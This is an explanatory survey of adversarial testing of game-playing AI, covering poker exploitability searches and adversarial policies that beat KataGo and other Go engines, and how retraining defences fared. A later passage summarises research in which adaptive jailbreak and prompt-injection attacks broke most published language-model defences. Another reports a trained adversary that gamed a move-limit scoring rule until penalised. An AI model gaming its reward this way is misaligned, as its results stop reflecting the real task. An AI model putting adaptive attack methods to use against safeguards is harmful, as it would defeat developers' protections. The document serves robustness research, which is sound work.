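*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) presented a no-limit program that solves the next part of the game at each decision, rather than solving a simplified game in advance. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of later play. The program played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and, after a correction for luck, won by an average of 486 mbb per hand.

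The team then attacked it with LBR, which lost at every setting. In the table, positive numbers are LBR's winnings in mbb per hand. Full Cards, a program that Lisý and Bowling had also tested, plays with a smaller stack and distinguishes every hand, but its strategy covers only a few bet sizes.

| Victim | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, second round only |
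|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

This failed search is much better evidence than most because the other rows are positive controls. The same attack at the same settings won heavily from three competition programs, so DeepStack very probably lacks the errors those programs make when they group hands together. The team also chose the last setting to target the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its networks. In a further test, they varied the bets DeepStack itself could consider, and LBR still lost at least about 400 mbb per hand.

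All four 95% intervals for DeepStack lie entirely below zero, so luck does not explain LBR's losses either. But these losses give no useful lower bound on exploitability, and the 0 listed for DeepStack in the paper's main table means only that LBR could not find a positive lower bound.

Full Cards shows how misleading such a loss can be. In the first two columns, LBR loses to it just as it loses to DeepStack. For the second column, Lisý and Bowling could also compute a full best response limited to the same bets. That response won 90 mbb per hand, while LBR lost 536. LBR had missed the true value by 626 mbb per hand, more than DeepStack's margin over the professionals. When LBR could use bet sizes that Full Cards wasn't designed to handle, it won 2,403. DeepStack passed this harder test, which is a real difference between the programs, but the result doesn't rule out a weakness that an opponent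 could exploit only by planning several bets ahead.

LBR also becomes less effective as victims improve. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) tested LBR against strategies from different stages of training in Leduc poker, where they could compute the exact best response. After 34 rounds of training, the strategy was still exploitable, but LBR could no longer win anything from it, and LBR did worse against strategies from later rounds. If DeepStack is as close to perfect play as its designers intended, LBR would probably lose to it even if a better attacker could still win a worthwhile amount.

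If the errors of DeepStack's networks are below ε and it runs T rounds of solving at each decision, its exploitability is guaranteed to be below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. To play at human speed, however, the program considers only a few bet sizes at each step, and the team acknowledges that this voids the guarantee.

Moravčík and colleagues offered two explanations for LBR's failure. DeepStack might be substantially less exploitable than earlier programs, or finding its weaknesses might take a more sophisticated search. Both may be true, and we cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The result supports the claim that DeepStack is harder to exploit with LBR than its predecessors, but it does not support any particular figure for DeepStack's exploitability.

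### Deeper searches

Lisý, who worked on LBR and DeepStack, developed a more sophisticated search in a later paper with Milec. Continual depth-limited best response (CDBR) looks several actions ahead with the victim's strategy fixed. Beyond that horizon, it assumes that both sides play perfectly, whereas LBR assumes that they only check and call. If the position values at the horizon are exact, CDBR provably does at least as well as perfect play, so against a strong victim it would break even at worst, instead of losing by hundreds of mbb.

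Against random play in Leduc, CDBR recovered 74% of the exact value when it looked one action ahead, 96% with three and 97% with five. In versions of Goofspiel with four to six cards, looking three actions ahead was enough to recover the full value. A longer horizon does not always help, because the search may exploit an early mistake and never reach a part of the game where the victim makes a bigger one.

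*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) instead keeps the victim's strategy fixed beyond the horizon as well, so the attacker can find its best response in a single backward pass, much as in the one-card example.

Milec and colleagues attacked Slumbot but not DeepStack. CDBR won 1,774 mbb per hand, with a 95% margin of 137, while LBR won 1,388. The learned attack by Timbers and colleagues had won 1,259 from the same version of Slumbot. This version differed from the one in the table above, and making LBR wait before betting no longer helped against it. Slumbot's exploitability is probably at least 1,774, so the learned attack probably recovered at most about 71% of it, compared with 95% or more in the small games. The 71% figure is slightly rough because Timbers and colleagues gave no margin of error.

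### Larger games with exact answers

Until recently, a wide gap separated toy games from games in which the true exploitability is unknown. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) still computes exact best responses to evaluate agents, because brittle agents that only exploit their opponents' quirks can do well in matches against fixed opponents. But such computations are often done on very small games. For example, the test game in *StratFormer* (2026) has 936 information sets.

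Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability computations for five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets. One is a dice game, and the others are versions of noughts and crosses and of the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Computing an agent's exploitability takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on an ordinary computer.

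The team used these computations to compare seven training algorithms in 7,000 runs. Simple methods, including PPO, did at least as well as algorithms designed for games with hidden information. One of those specialized algorithms, PSRO, repeatedly trains a new best response to a mixture of its earlier policies. In one version of Hex on a 3-by-3 board, several configurations of PSRO reached perfect play from some random starting points but not from others. Training a best response is only part of PSRO, so this result doesn't directly measure how reliable learned attackers are, but it is a reason to distrust a single training run even in a game this small.

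These experiments grade agents by their exploitability. A tester could use the same software to grade attackers by freezing a trained agent, running an attack on it, and comparing the winnings with the agent's exact exploitability. Very small games allow a quick check. *BluffJAX* (2026) gives the exploitability of random play as 0.4583 in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and 2.3736 in Leduc, so an attacker that earns much less than this against a random player, averaged over both seats, probably has a bug. Some software reports the sum of the two players' exploitabilities and some reports the average, so the tester also has to check which one is used.

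### From poker to Go

An attack that recovers 98% of the exact value in Leduc may be far less successful in Go. Rudolph and colleagues argue that small and large games pose fundamentally different challenges. In a small game, an agent has to learn precise play for a few recurring situations, while in a large one it must play well in a vast number of situations that it never met in training. This difference probably matters even more to an attacker. In Leduc, nearly random play soon reaches every situation in which the victim goes wrong, whereas the cyclic attack on KataGo takes more than a hundred moves to set up.

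Poker also gives the attacker a more informative reward. An attacker that cuts its losses from 400 to 350 mbb per hand gets a higher reward, whereas a narrower loss in Go earns it nothing extra. Poker results may therefore overstate how well a similar search would work in Go, even when the two games are similar in size.

The results so far are consistent with this objection. The learned attack recovered at least 95% of the exact value in the small games and about 90% against a random player in limit hold'em, but at most 71% against Slumbot in the no-limit game. In Go, its success depended heavily on the order of its opponents. Game size may not be the only cause, because the victims in the larger games were often stronger too.

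Small games are most useful as positive controls that rule out bad attacks. An attack that passes in Leduc can find a best response when exploration is easy, but a tester should not use the 98% to estimate its detection power in Go.

A series of games would be more informative than a single one. A tester could run the same attack in Leduc, in limit hold'em and in the five games from Rudolph and colleagues, always against victims trained by self-play, and see whether the share of exploitability it recovers falls as the games grow. A failed attack in Go should be weaker evidence of robustness if the share falls steadily and somewhat stronger evidence if it stays high, although even limit hold'em, with about 10^18 states, is tiny next to Go's 10^170.

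## Old attacks replayed against retrained versions of an engine

Training a new adversary against a strong Go engine can take hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. Testing the new version against an unchanged adversary that beat an earlier one takes much less compute. If the old adversary now loses, the developers may conclude that they have fixed the flaw. Researchers later trained new adversaries against KataGo's improved networks, so we can check which weaknesses the replays failed to reveal.

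### Versions that nobody had defended

An old attack can fail against a version of an engine that was never trained to resist it. Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic adversary against a series of KataGo networks, first a very early one, then one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and finally the 2022 network. All of them had the passing patch, but none had trained against rings. Early in its training, the adversary beat the earliest network but did poorly against the two stronger ones. By the end, it easily beat the two stronger networks but did poorly against the earliest and weakest.

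A Go expert on the team reviewed a sample of games to find out why. At about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by giving up most of the board, letting its opponent form a huge group, and surrounding that group with stones that the opponent could capture at any time. The stronger networks did not defend against this. The earliest network often made defensive moves when far ahead, including many of these captures, some of which happened to save the group. The expert compared this with human beginners, who make many random defensive moves because they cannot tell when they need one. The adversary still won some games against this network, which suggests that it did not recognize the trap either.

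Wang and colleagues take the poor transfer as a sign that each version has its own vulnerabilities. The expert's analysis also allows that the versions may share a weakness but differ in how easily one particular adversary can exploit it. A network that survives because of its habits is still vulnerable to an attacker who learns to play around them. An old adversary's win rate does not distinguish such a network from one that judges the position correctly.

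### Training on ring positions

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, began training the engine against the cyclic attack. He picked positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. KataGo still played both sides, so it never trained against the adversary itself.

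This small change was enough to stop the original attack. The adversary won all 50 games against the last 60-block network from before the change, when that network used 200 visits. (A block is a group of layers, so the number indicates the network's depth.) Against a network of the same size from May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games when the network played without search, and none of 400 when the network used 1,600 visits. With no wins in 400 games, the 95% upper limit on the adversary's win rate at that setting is about 0.75%. The 50 wins against the older network serve as a positive control, because they rule out a broken adversary or a larger network as the reason for the drop.

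The training also seems to have changed how KataGo judges rings. Wang and colleagues compared the 2022 network with a later version that had trained on ring positions, and found a notable difference in the channels that respond to whether a ring is complete. On a board with a ring, the training had changed these channels much as breaking the ring would have.

The researchers then trained the cyclic adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks that had been trained on the ring positions. After that, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. The old version had lost every game at an easier setting than either of these. The new attack still captured a ring, but according to the team's web page *Early adversarial training*, the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

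The 400 losses correctly measured one adversary, but the network had learned from positions in that adversary's own games. Replaying the adversary therefore tested whether the training had worked on the examples it used. It did not test whether the training also works on rings that look a little different, which is what matters against a new attacker.

The additional training made the adversary more specialised. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 56%, although that network had never trained on rings. It also won only 13% of games at 4,096 visits against one of KataGo's 18-block networks, a new design whose first official network KataGo uploaded in March 2023. A tester who replayed the adversary only against that network might have thought the new design was much safer.

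### The continuous and gift adversaries

By December 2023, KataGo had done about 3.3 times as much training with ring positions as the May network. Go players online had found other kinds of rings that fooled it, and as Wu added these, the share of games that started from special positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries to beat the December network.

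One of them, continuous-adversary, started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained for another 1,098 GPU-days. The team kept switching its opponent to KataGo's latest release. The adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, again by capturing rings.

The other, gift-adversary, started from an early version of the original cyclic adversary that had not yet converged on the ring attack. After 1,697 more GPU-days of training, it won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits. The team estimates that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

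The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which one of its groups looks dead. KataGo then plays an unnecessary stone that lets the adversary capture two stones at once. KataGo needs to take one stone back immediately to limit the damage, but that would repeat an earlier position. The group that looked dead survives, and KataGo usually loses. The mistake is hard to explain because KataGo trained with superko and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The unnecessary stone would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

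The researchers also had to make sure the adversary's wins were real. Partway through training, it had learned to drag games out with long ko fights until they reached a limit of 900 moves. The software then scored the board as it stood, so the adversary might have won games it would have lost if play had continued. When the team began to count such games as losses, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. A larger penalty brought it to zero.

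Unlike the best cyclic attacks, the gift attack fails against deep search, and its win rate drops sharply when the victim uses more than 1,024 visits. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but does not search far enough ahead to find the consequences. These come a small, fixed number of moves later, so extra search tends to reveal them. In a cyclic attack, the adversary can put many more moves between the mistake and the capture. The team's Go expert reproduced the gift attack by hand against the December network at one visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits.

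### A flaw older than the attack

Tseng and colleagues got misleading results when they replayed gift-adversary against other networks. The adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits, and did poorly against older 18-block networks. The team considered whether KataGo had developed the flaw only recently, or whether the adversary had learned to set up the trap only against the December network.

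Wu then found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the adversary's games. The flaw was therefore older than the win rates suggested, and the adversary had probably been unable to lead the other networks into it. Anyone relying on the win rates alone would have dated the flaw to late 2023 and might have searched for a change in KataGo's training that caused it.

Wu's check takes much less compute than training a new adversary. A tester can take positions from an attack's successful games and see whether the new network correctly evaluates who is winning. If it doesn't, the flaw is still there, regardless of the replayed adversary's win rate. Correct evaluations are weaker evidence that the flaw is gone, because they cover only those positions and similar ones.

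### Patched again, beaten again

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Until then, continuous-adversary had worked against every 18-block network the team tested it against, including networks released after the adversary's training had ended, so ordinary training had not removed the weakness. Once KataGo trained on the new positions, the adversary's win rate fell quickly. Against the May 2024 network, continuous-adversary won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and gift-adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

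Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, big-adversary, named for the large, oblong rings it creates. They started it from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for 293 GPU-days. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, and 56% at 65,536.

| Adversary | Target network | Starting point | Further training (GPU-days) | Win rate against the target | Win rate against the May 2024 network |
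|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cyclic adversary | May 2023 | Original cyclic adversary | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 | Not reported |
| continuous-adversary | December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic adversary | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 3% at 4,096 visits |
| gift-adversary | December 2023 | Early version of the cyclic adversary | 1,697 | 91% at 512 visits | 0% at 512 visits |
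| big-adversary | May 2024 | Fine-tuned cyclic adversary | 293 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | Its own target |

big-adversary needed about a quarter as much further training as continuous-adversary, although both started from the same network and its target had trained on more attacks. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the May 2024 network was easier to exploit. They suspect that continuous-adversary lost time on its long curriculum, which took it through 17 successive KataGo releases. big-adversary trained only against its final target, which began at 16 visits and gradually searched more. They also think that continuous-adversary happened to find a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve by small changes. The stones inside its rings nearly always form the same shape.

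Two other results support this account. At 65,536 visits, big-adversary won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network despite never having trained against it, while continuous-adversary won 27%. The Go expert also found big-adversary's strategy much easier to copy. He beat the December network on his third attempt with that strategy, at 4,096 visits, but needed more than 20 attempts with continuous-adversary's strategy, at 512 visits.

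The December network therefore already had the weakness that big-adversary exploits, but a search of 1,098 GPU-days missed it and found a more awkward one instead. How much training continuous-adversary needed depended on the path that search took at least as much as on the strength of the network.

### Replaying newer attacks against older networks

Attacks replayed against older networks often succeed. For example, big-adversary beats earlier 18-block networks as well as its own target, probably because the older networks never trained on anything like it. A later network, by contrast, may have trained on the attack being replayed.

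Attacks can also carry over between separate lines of development. The adversary a9, trained to beat the team's own hardened engine v9, won 66% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without having been trained against it. In the other direction, continuous-adversary won only 5% of its games against v9. If KataGo's developers had tested the December network only with the original cyclic adversary, they would have thought it safe, but replaying a9 would have revealed a serious weakness with almost no extra work.

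Replaying many attacks makes sense, particularly attacks the engine has not trained on. A single success shows that a weakness remains. If every attack fails, that is more reassuring than one failure, but a new adversary may still find a variation that they all missed.

### ResTNet

Researchers have also used the cyclic adversary to test a different type of network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) present ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained a ten-block version on a million games between strong human players, and a purely convolutional network on the same games for comparison.

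The test used 24 positions from games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo, each of which already contained a ring. Each network played 30 games against the adversary from every position, 720 games in all. The adversary won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted more accurately which player would own each point at the end of the game, with an average squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network.

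Starting from a ring avoids the problem that made gift-adversary's results misleading. The adversary does not have to lure the network into the position, so the test mainly measures whether the network can handle it. By this measure, ResTNet is a clear improvement, though it still lost nearly a quarter of the games.

However, the test used a fixed adversary. The paper's original title called ResTNet a defence against adversarial policies, but Ju and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against it. The 24 positions contained rings that the adversary had learned to build against KataGo, and a new adversary could look for shapes that ResTNet judges badly. The 720 games are also less informative than games from 720 different positions would be, because they come from only 24 starting positions. Ju and colleagues suggest testing ResTNet with other adversarial strategies. Such tests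 matter because a retrained cyclic attack also beat the vision-transformer engine that Tseng and colleagues built.

ResTNet's result is therefore comparable to the May 2023 network's record against the original adversary. The May network did even better in that replay, but still lost almost half its games to the retrained adversary.

### The same lesson outside Go

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker trains or redesigns against the defended system. By 2020, such attacks were the standard way to test defences for image classifiers, but they were often not good enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the designers had all tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, so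 the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and have to be tailored to each defence. An adaptive attack can therefore fail too, as two newly trained adversaries did against v9 at high visits.

Many language-model researchers went back to fixed tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content its developers forbid, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

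One of these defences, like KataGo's, involved training a model on known attacks. A fixed set of test attacks had a 2% success rate against the model, but when Nasr and colleagues ran a search that adjusted its attacks to the model's responses, the rate was 96%. They argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise, and that the only such training known to give meaningful robustness generates new attacks as it runs. Even that training protects only against the types of attack it generates.

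Automated searches also missed weaknesses that people found. In a competition with more than 500 participants, the humans together succeeded in all the selected scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because many people were trying at once, but it is still a reason to supplement automated attacks with human ones, as the team's Go expert did.

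Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Every Go engine almost certainly has some exploit, so a large part of the question in Go is how much computing power it takes to find one.

### What the defences achieved

The researchers who attacked KataGo write on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. A published adversary will probably lose to a network that has trained on its games. This protection is useful because copying an existing exploit takes far less skill and computation than finding a new one.

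New attacks also took more compute. Training big-adversary and its predecessors took about 3,700 GPU-days, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The original cyclic adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days and won 97%. But KataGo's training compute had grown even faster, so the attack's compute fell slightly as a share of the victim's, from about 10% to 9%.

It is difficult to say how much more compute an attacker would need for a higher win rate. From the training curve of the adversary that won 47% against the May 2023 network, Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that reaching 90% might take 10,000 GPU-days. Big-adversary, which started from that adversary, reached 75% against a later, better-defended network after only 293 GPU-days. The comparison is inexact, because the networks and training settings differed and 75% is well short of 90%, but it shows that it is risky to predict the compute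 needed for the next attack from one adversary's slow progress. The team stopped training big-adversary while its win rate was still rising, because further games required a lot of compute.

The defences may also have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is why continuous-adversary relies on nearly the same shape every time. A narrow attack is harder to find and easier to patch, which would fit how quickly continuous-adversary's win rate fell after February 2024. The big-adversary attack weakens this argument, because it was easier to find and easier for a human to copy.

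Wu's method is also limited because it requires examples of the attack. The researchers gave him their game records, but an attacker who wanted to keep winning would have no reason to share them. KataGo could then train only on attacks that its developers or users had discovered themselves.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect a Go engine completely. To produce that variety, developers would need a way to train adversaries with much less compute. Alternatively, developers could update the engine while attackers are still learning to exploit it, so that the attackers no longer face a fixed victim.

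### KataGo since May 2024

Tseng and colleagues attacked official KataGo networks only up to the May 2024 network. That month, KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger, 28-block design. The team did not test these because that would have required merging a new version of KataGo into its modified software.

The win rates from 2024 do not carry over directly to KataGo's newer networks, which have trained for longer and may have seen more attacks. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for KataGo's software release of 25 May 2026, directs users to the latest networks. The developers were still asking volunteers to donate GPU time for further training.

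If nobody has published a successful attack on a particular network, that alone is weak evidence that the network is robust. Perhaps nobody has tried. Or somebody may have tried and failed without publishing the result, so outsiders cannot tell how good the search was. A published failure would be more useful if it gave the starting network, the curriculum, the amount of training and the win rates at several visit counts.

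The record so far gives more reason to doubt that retrained networks are secure than to trust them. Researchers trained new adversaries against official networks from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, all of which had trained on ring positions, and each network lost at least 47% of its games to one of them at 4,096 visits. Three cases are a small sample, and the same group produced all three with similar methods. Still, the May 2023 network had looked safe when it beat the original adversary 400 times in a row. A developer could easily replay big-adversary against a network from 2026, but if that network had trained on big-adversary's games, even another 400 straight wins would be little evidence that it could withstand a newly trained adversary.

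## Attacks carried from KataGo to Leela Zero and other engines

Leela Zero's final network dates from February 2021, more than a year before anyone published the cyclic attack, so training against that attack cannot explain why it beat the cyclic adversary in 124 of 132 games. Either Leela Zero evaluates cyclic groups better than KataGo does, or the adversary could not set up the cyclic position against an opponent it had not trained against.

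### The experiment

Wang and colleagues took the adversary that had won 97.3% of its games against KataGo and played it, unchanged, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The intervals below are calculated from the game counts using the exact binomial method.

| Victim | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, final network | Up to 40,000 visits, no time limit | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 2.7% to 11.6% |
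| ELF OpenGo, final network | 80,000 rounds of search | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1.2% to 8.0% |

The intervals overlap too much to tell which of the two engines is easier to beat. Both were probably playing above human level, since at these settings each won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits.

The researchers turned off resignation, so the engines played on in lost positions. The team's web page *Transfer* shows two of the adversary's wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. A Go board has 361 points and White received 6.5 in compensation, so the adversary owned the entire board at the end of both games.

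The adversary was handicapped because it had never trained against these engines and still predicted their replies with KataGo's network. At each of the opponent's turns in the search tree, it sampled a move from KataGo's probabilities and continued searching from there. If Leela Zero then played a move to which KataGo gave a very low probability, most of that search was wasted. Connecting the search to the other engines' networks would have taken a lot of extra programming, so the team kept KataGo's network.

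It is unclear how much the wrong predictions lower the adversary's win rate. An earlier adversary from the same team, which tricked KataGo into passing too soon, won 15% of its games against KataGo at 8 visits when it predicted replies from the network alone, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. But that trick depends on knowing when KataGo will pass, and the cyclic adversary gained nothing from exact simulation against KataGo at up to 128 visits. Running the cyclic adversary without search against both engines would help answer the question, because it would then make no predictions. If its win rate held up better against Leela Zero than against KataGo, the wrong predictions probably account for much of its lower win rate against Leela Zero.

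### Two readings

The low win rates led to a dispute in 2023 in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about humans who had learned to carry out the attack. One commenter took the poor transfer to mean that the attack exposed a problem with one particular engine. The researchers replied that even a 3.5% win rate was far too high for such a weak player, and that the adversary won these games by capturing rings.

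They supported this with a calculation based on Elo ratings, which predict win rates from the difference between two players' ratings. The top human player at the time was rated 3,828. Someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would be rated about 3,245, enough for the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so by this measure the adversary should play like a strong professional, but it loses to novices.

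The calculation again suggests a flaw rather than general skill, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is in the other engines. A 6% win rate could mean that Leela Zero misjudges nearly every large ring but rarely builds one, or that it builds many and misjudges only a few. The commenter withdrew the objection after learning that a human had beaten Leela Zero with the same strategy and that other engines misjudged similar positions.

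### People who learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy, without computer help, to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. By move 61 he had built a small group for Leela Zero to surround. At move 95 he passed up a safe connection so he could keep encircling Leela Zero's stones, and by move 156 he had enclosed the ring. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it did not respond to the threat in time and resigned at move 199.

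One win is not enough to estimate a win rate, but *Human games*, another of the team's web pages, reports that Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The 95% interval for that win rate runs from 30% to 93%, and even the lower end is well above the adversary's result. Leela Zero used less search in those games, which may explain part of the difference.

Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available on the KGS server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He played too few games to show that KataGo is easier for him to beat than Leela Zero, whereas the adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo and 6% against Leela Zero. Pelrine had less access to Leela Zero than the adversary had to KataGo, because he could not query its network and had far fewer games to learn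 from. His results suggest that the general strategy transfers much better than the adversary's particular way of playing it.

Wang and colleagues report that other people have used cyclic attacks to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, and Tseng and colleagues add Golaxy. Tencent's FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, so an outsider cannot download their networks and train an adversary against them. An attacker could still learn the strategy on KataGo and then try it on these engines.

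These reports show that the flaw is widespread, but they list successes without the number of attempts, so readers cannot use them to compare the engines. The engines are also not fully independent. Leela Zero's creator co-wrote the paper on Sai, and the two closed engines probably follow much the same design as the others.

### Misjudging a ring and being led into one

David Wu tested the engines more directly by setting up positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another open reimplementation of AlphaZero's method) and looking at the moves and win probabilities their networks gave. He reported, without giving figures, that all three badly misjudged positions with rings, as KataGo does. A video by a Go player showed KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy making similar errors.

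If the engines share the error, something else must explain the adversary's poor results. Wu's explanation is that an engine can lose to the cyclic attack only if it misjudges the ring and also plays the moves that lead to it. For most of the game the adversary is far behind, so its opponent has many moves that all seem to win easily, and engines differ in which they prefer. Leela Zero may strengthen a group or capture a few stones for ordinary reasons and ruin the trap without recognising it.

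An adversary can deal with accidental escapes by playing so that few exist, which should work against any engine that misjudges rings. It can also leave many escapes open, as long as its usual opponent never takes them. Training against KataGo rewards both approaches equally if they win equally often, and an adversary that plays a huge number of games against the same networks can learn their habits very precisely. Wu thinks this pushed the adversary towards the second approach.

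Wu noticed that after the adversary reached a winning position, it often made several mistakes that would have let its opponent escape. KataGo rarely took advantage of them, so training never corrected them. Human attackers usually closed off the escapes once they were winning. They were less reliable than the adversary at setting up the trap against KataGo, but he thought their play would carry over better to other engines.

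A small difference in habits could produce this large difference in results. Suppose the trap has to survive 100 replies, each with the same independent chance c of ruining it by accident. The adversary then wins with probability (1 − c)¹⁰⁰. A 97% win rate requires c to be about 0.03%, and a 6% win rate requires about 2.8%. Leela Zero would need to ruin the trap only about once in 36 moves, which it could do without understanding rings any better than KataGo.

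Wu based this account on watching games rather than on a systematic count. Sorting the adversary's 124 losses to Leela Zero by where the attack failed would test it. If Leela Zero usually avoided forming a ring, or broke out early by chance, that would support his account. If it often let the ring close and then defended it at the last moment, it probably judges rings better than KataGo does. The gift-adversary did poorly against older KataGo networks even though they misjudge the same positions, which already fits Wu's account.

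### Retraining the attack on a transformer engine

Nobody has compared the original adversary with a retrained one on Leela Zero. Tseng and colleagues ran the closest experiment, on their vision-transformer engine. The engine's 16-layer network divides the board into 2-by-2 patches, and in every layer each patch can exchange information with all the others. The engine trained for 563 GPU-days on games against itself, with no games by convolutional engines.

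The team estimates that the engine is just below the strongest humans at 32,768 visits and above them at 65,536. It played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and climbed as high as ninth place. It also won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, the team's page about the engine, it lost the other after falling behind in a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the same opening, so a separately trained engine with a different kind of network had developed another of KataGo's old weaknesses.

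The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine when the engine used 512 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against this engine, starting the engine at one visit and repeatedly doubling its visits up to 2,048. After 409 GPU-days, the adversary won 78% of its games against the engine at 65,536 visits. The two win rates understate the effect of the extra training, because the engine used 128 times as much search in the second test.

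The second test showed that the adversary's low win rate in the first came mainly from its lack of preparation. The first test alone would have made the transformer look about as resistant as ELF OpenGo. Retraining removed two handicaps at once, because the adversary practised against the transformer engine and its search now queried that engine's network. We therefore cannot tell how much each handicap had lowered the win rate.

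The attack also took a lot of compute compared with its target. The extra training alone took 409 GPU-days, 73% of the 563 used to train the engine. (Both figures are the team's estimates for more efficient arithmetic. The two runs actually took 711 and 1,247 GPU-days.) Including the original adversary's training, the total was 2,632 GPU-days, more than four times the engine's. An attacker with 563 GPU-days could instead train an equally good engine and expect to win about half the games. The 78% win rate therefore proves that the flaw exists, but gives little reason to think that exploiting it takes little compute relative to training the engine.

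For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional engine by the same method for 121 GPU-days. It was about as strong as an earlier, eight-layer version of the transformer. The adversary trained on the transformer also did very well against this engine, which it had never practised against, so its attack does not depend on the type of network.

The result also shows that zero-shot transfer can work well, although the conditions were favourable. The convolutional engine was weaker than the finished transformer, and the same team had trained both with similar settings, which may have made them play similarly. Leela Zero and KataGo, by contrast, came from separate projects.

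Both of the team's engines became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and their vulnerability tended to grow as they became stronger. The convolutional engine became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength. The finished transformer engine was still vulnerable.

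### Testing positions directly

Testing an engine on a constructed position avoids having to steer it into a trap. Tseng and colleagues gave the transformer engine an 11-by-11 position with a ring, which Black should win. At 512 visits, the engine estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average over ten trials. When they swapped one stone, which broke the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%.

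The second position serves as a control, because an engine that was generally bad on small boards, or at counting liberties, would probably have misjudged both positions. The result also weakens the objection that the transformer in the earlier experiment, with only 16 layers, may be too shallow to take in a whole 19-by-19 board. An 11-by-11 board should be much easier to take in. The researchers still don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

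Such tests need far less computation than full games. In a 300-move game, Leela Zero makes 150 moves, so at 40,000 visits per move it examines up to 6 million positions. The 132 games would require nearly 800 million. Testing ten constructed positions at the same setting would require 400,000, and testing the network without search takes only one evaluation per position. A tester could run the same paired positions on every available engine and publish the estimates, which would replace Wu's informal report with measurements.

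KataGo loses less often to the cyclic adversary when it searches more, but this may be because it builds fewer rings rather than because it judges them better. Wang and colleagues therefore tested its judgement separately on fixed positions. Pelrine picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The researchers also tried five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five, even at a billion visits.

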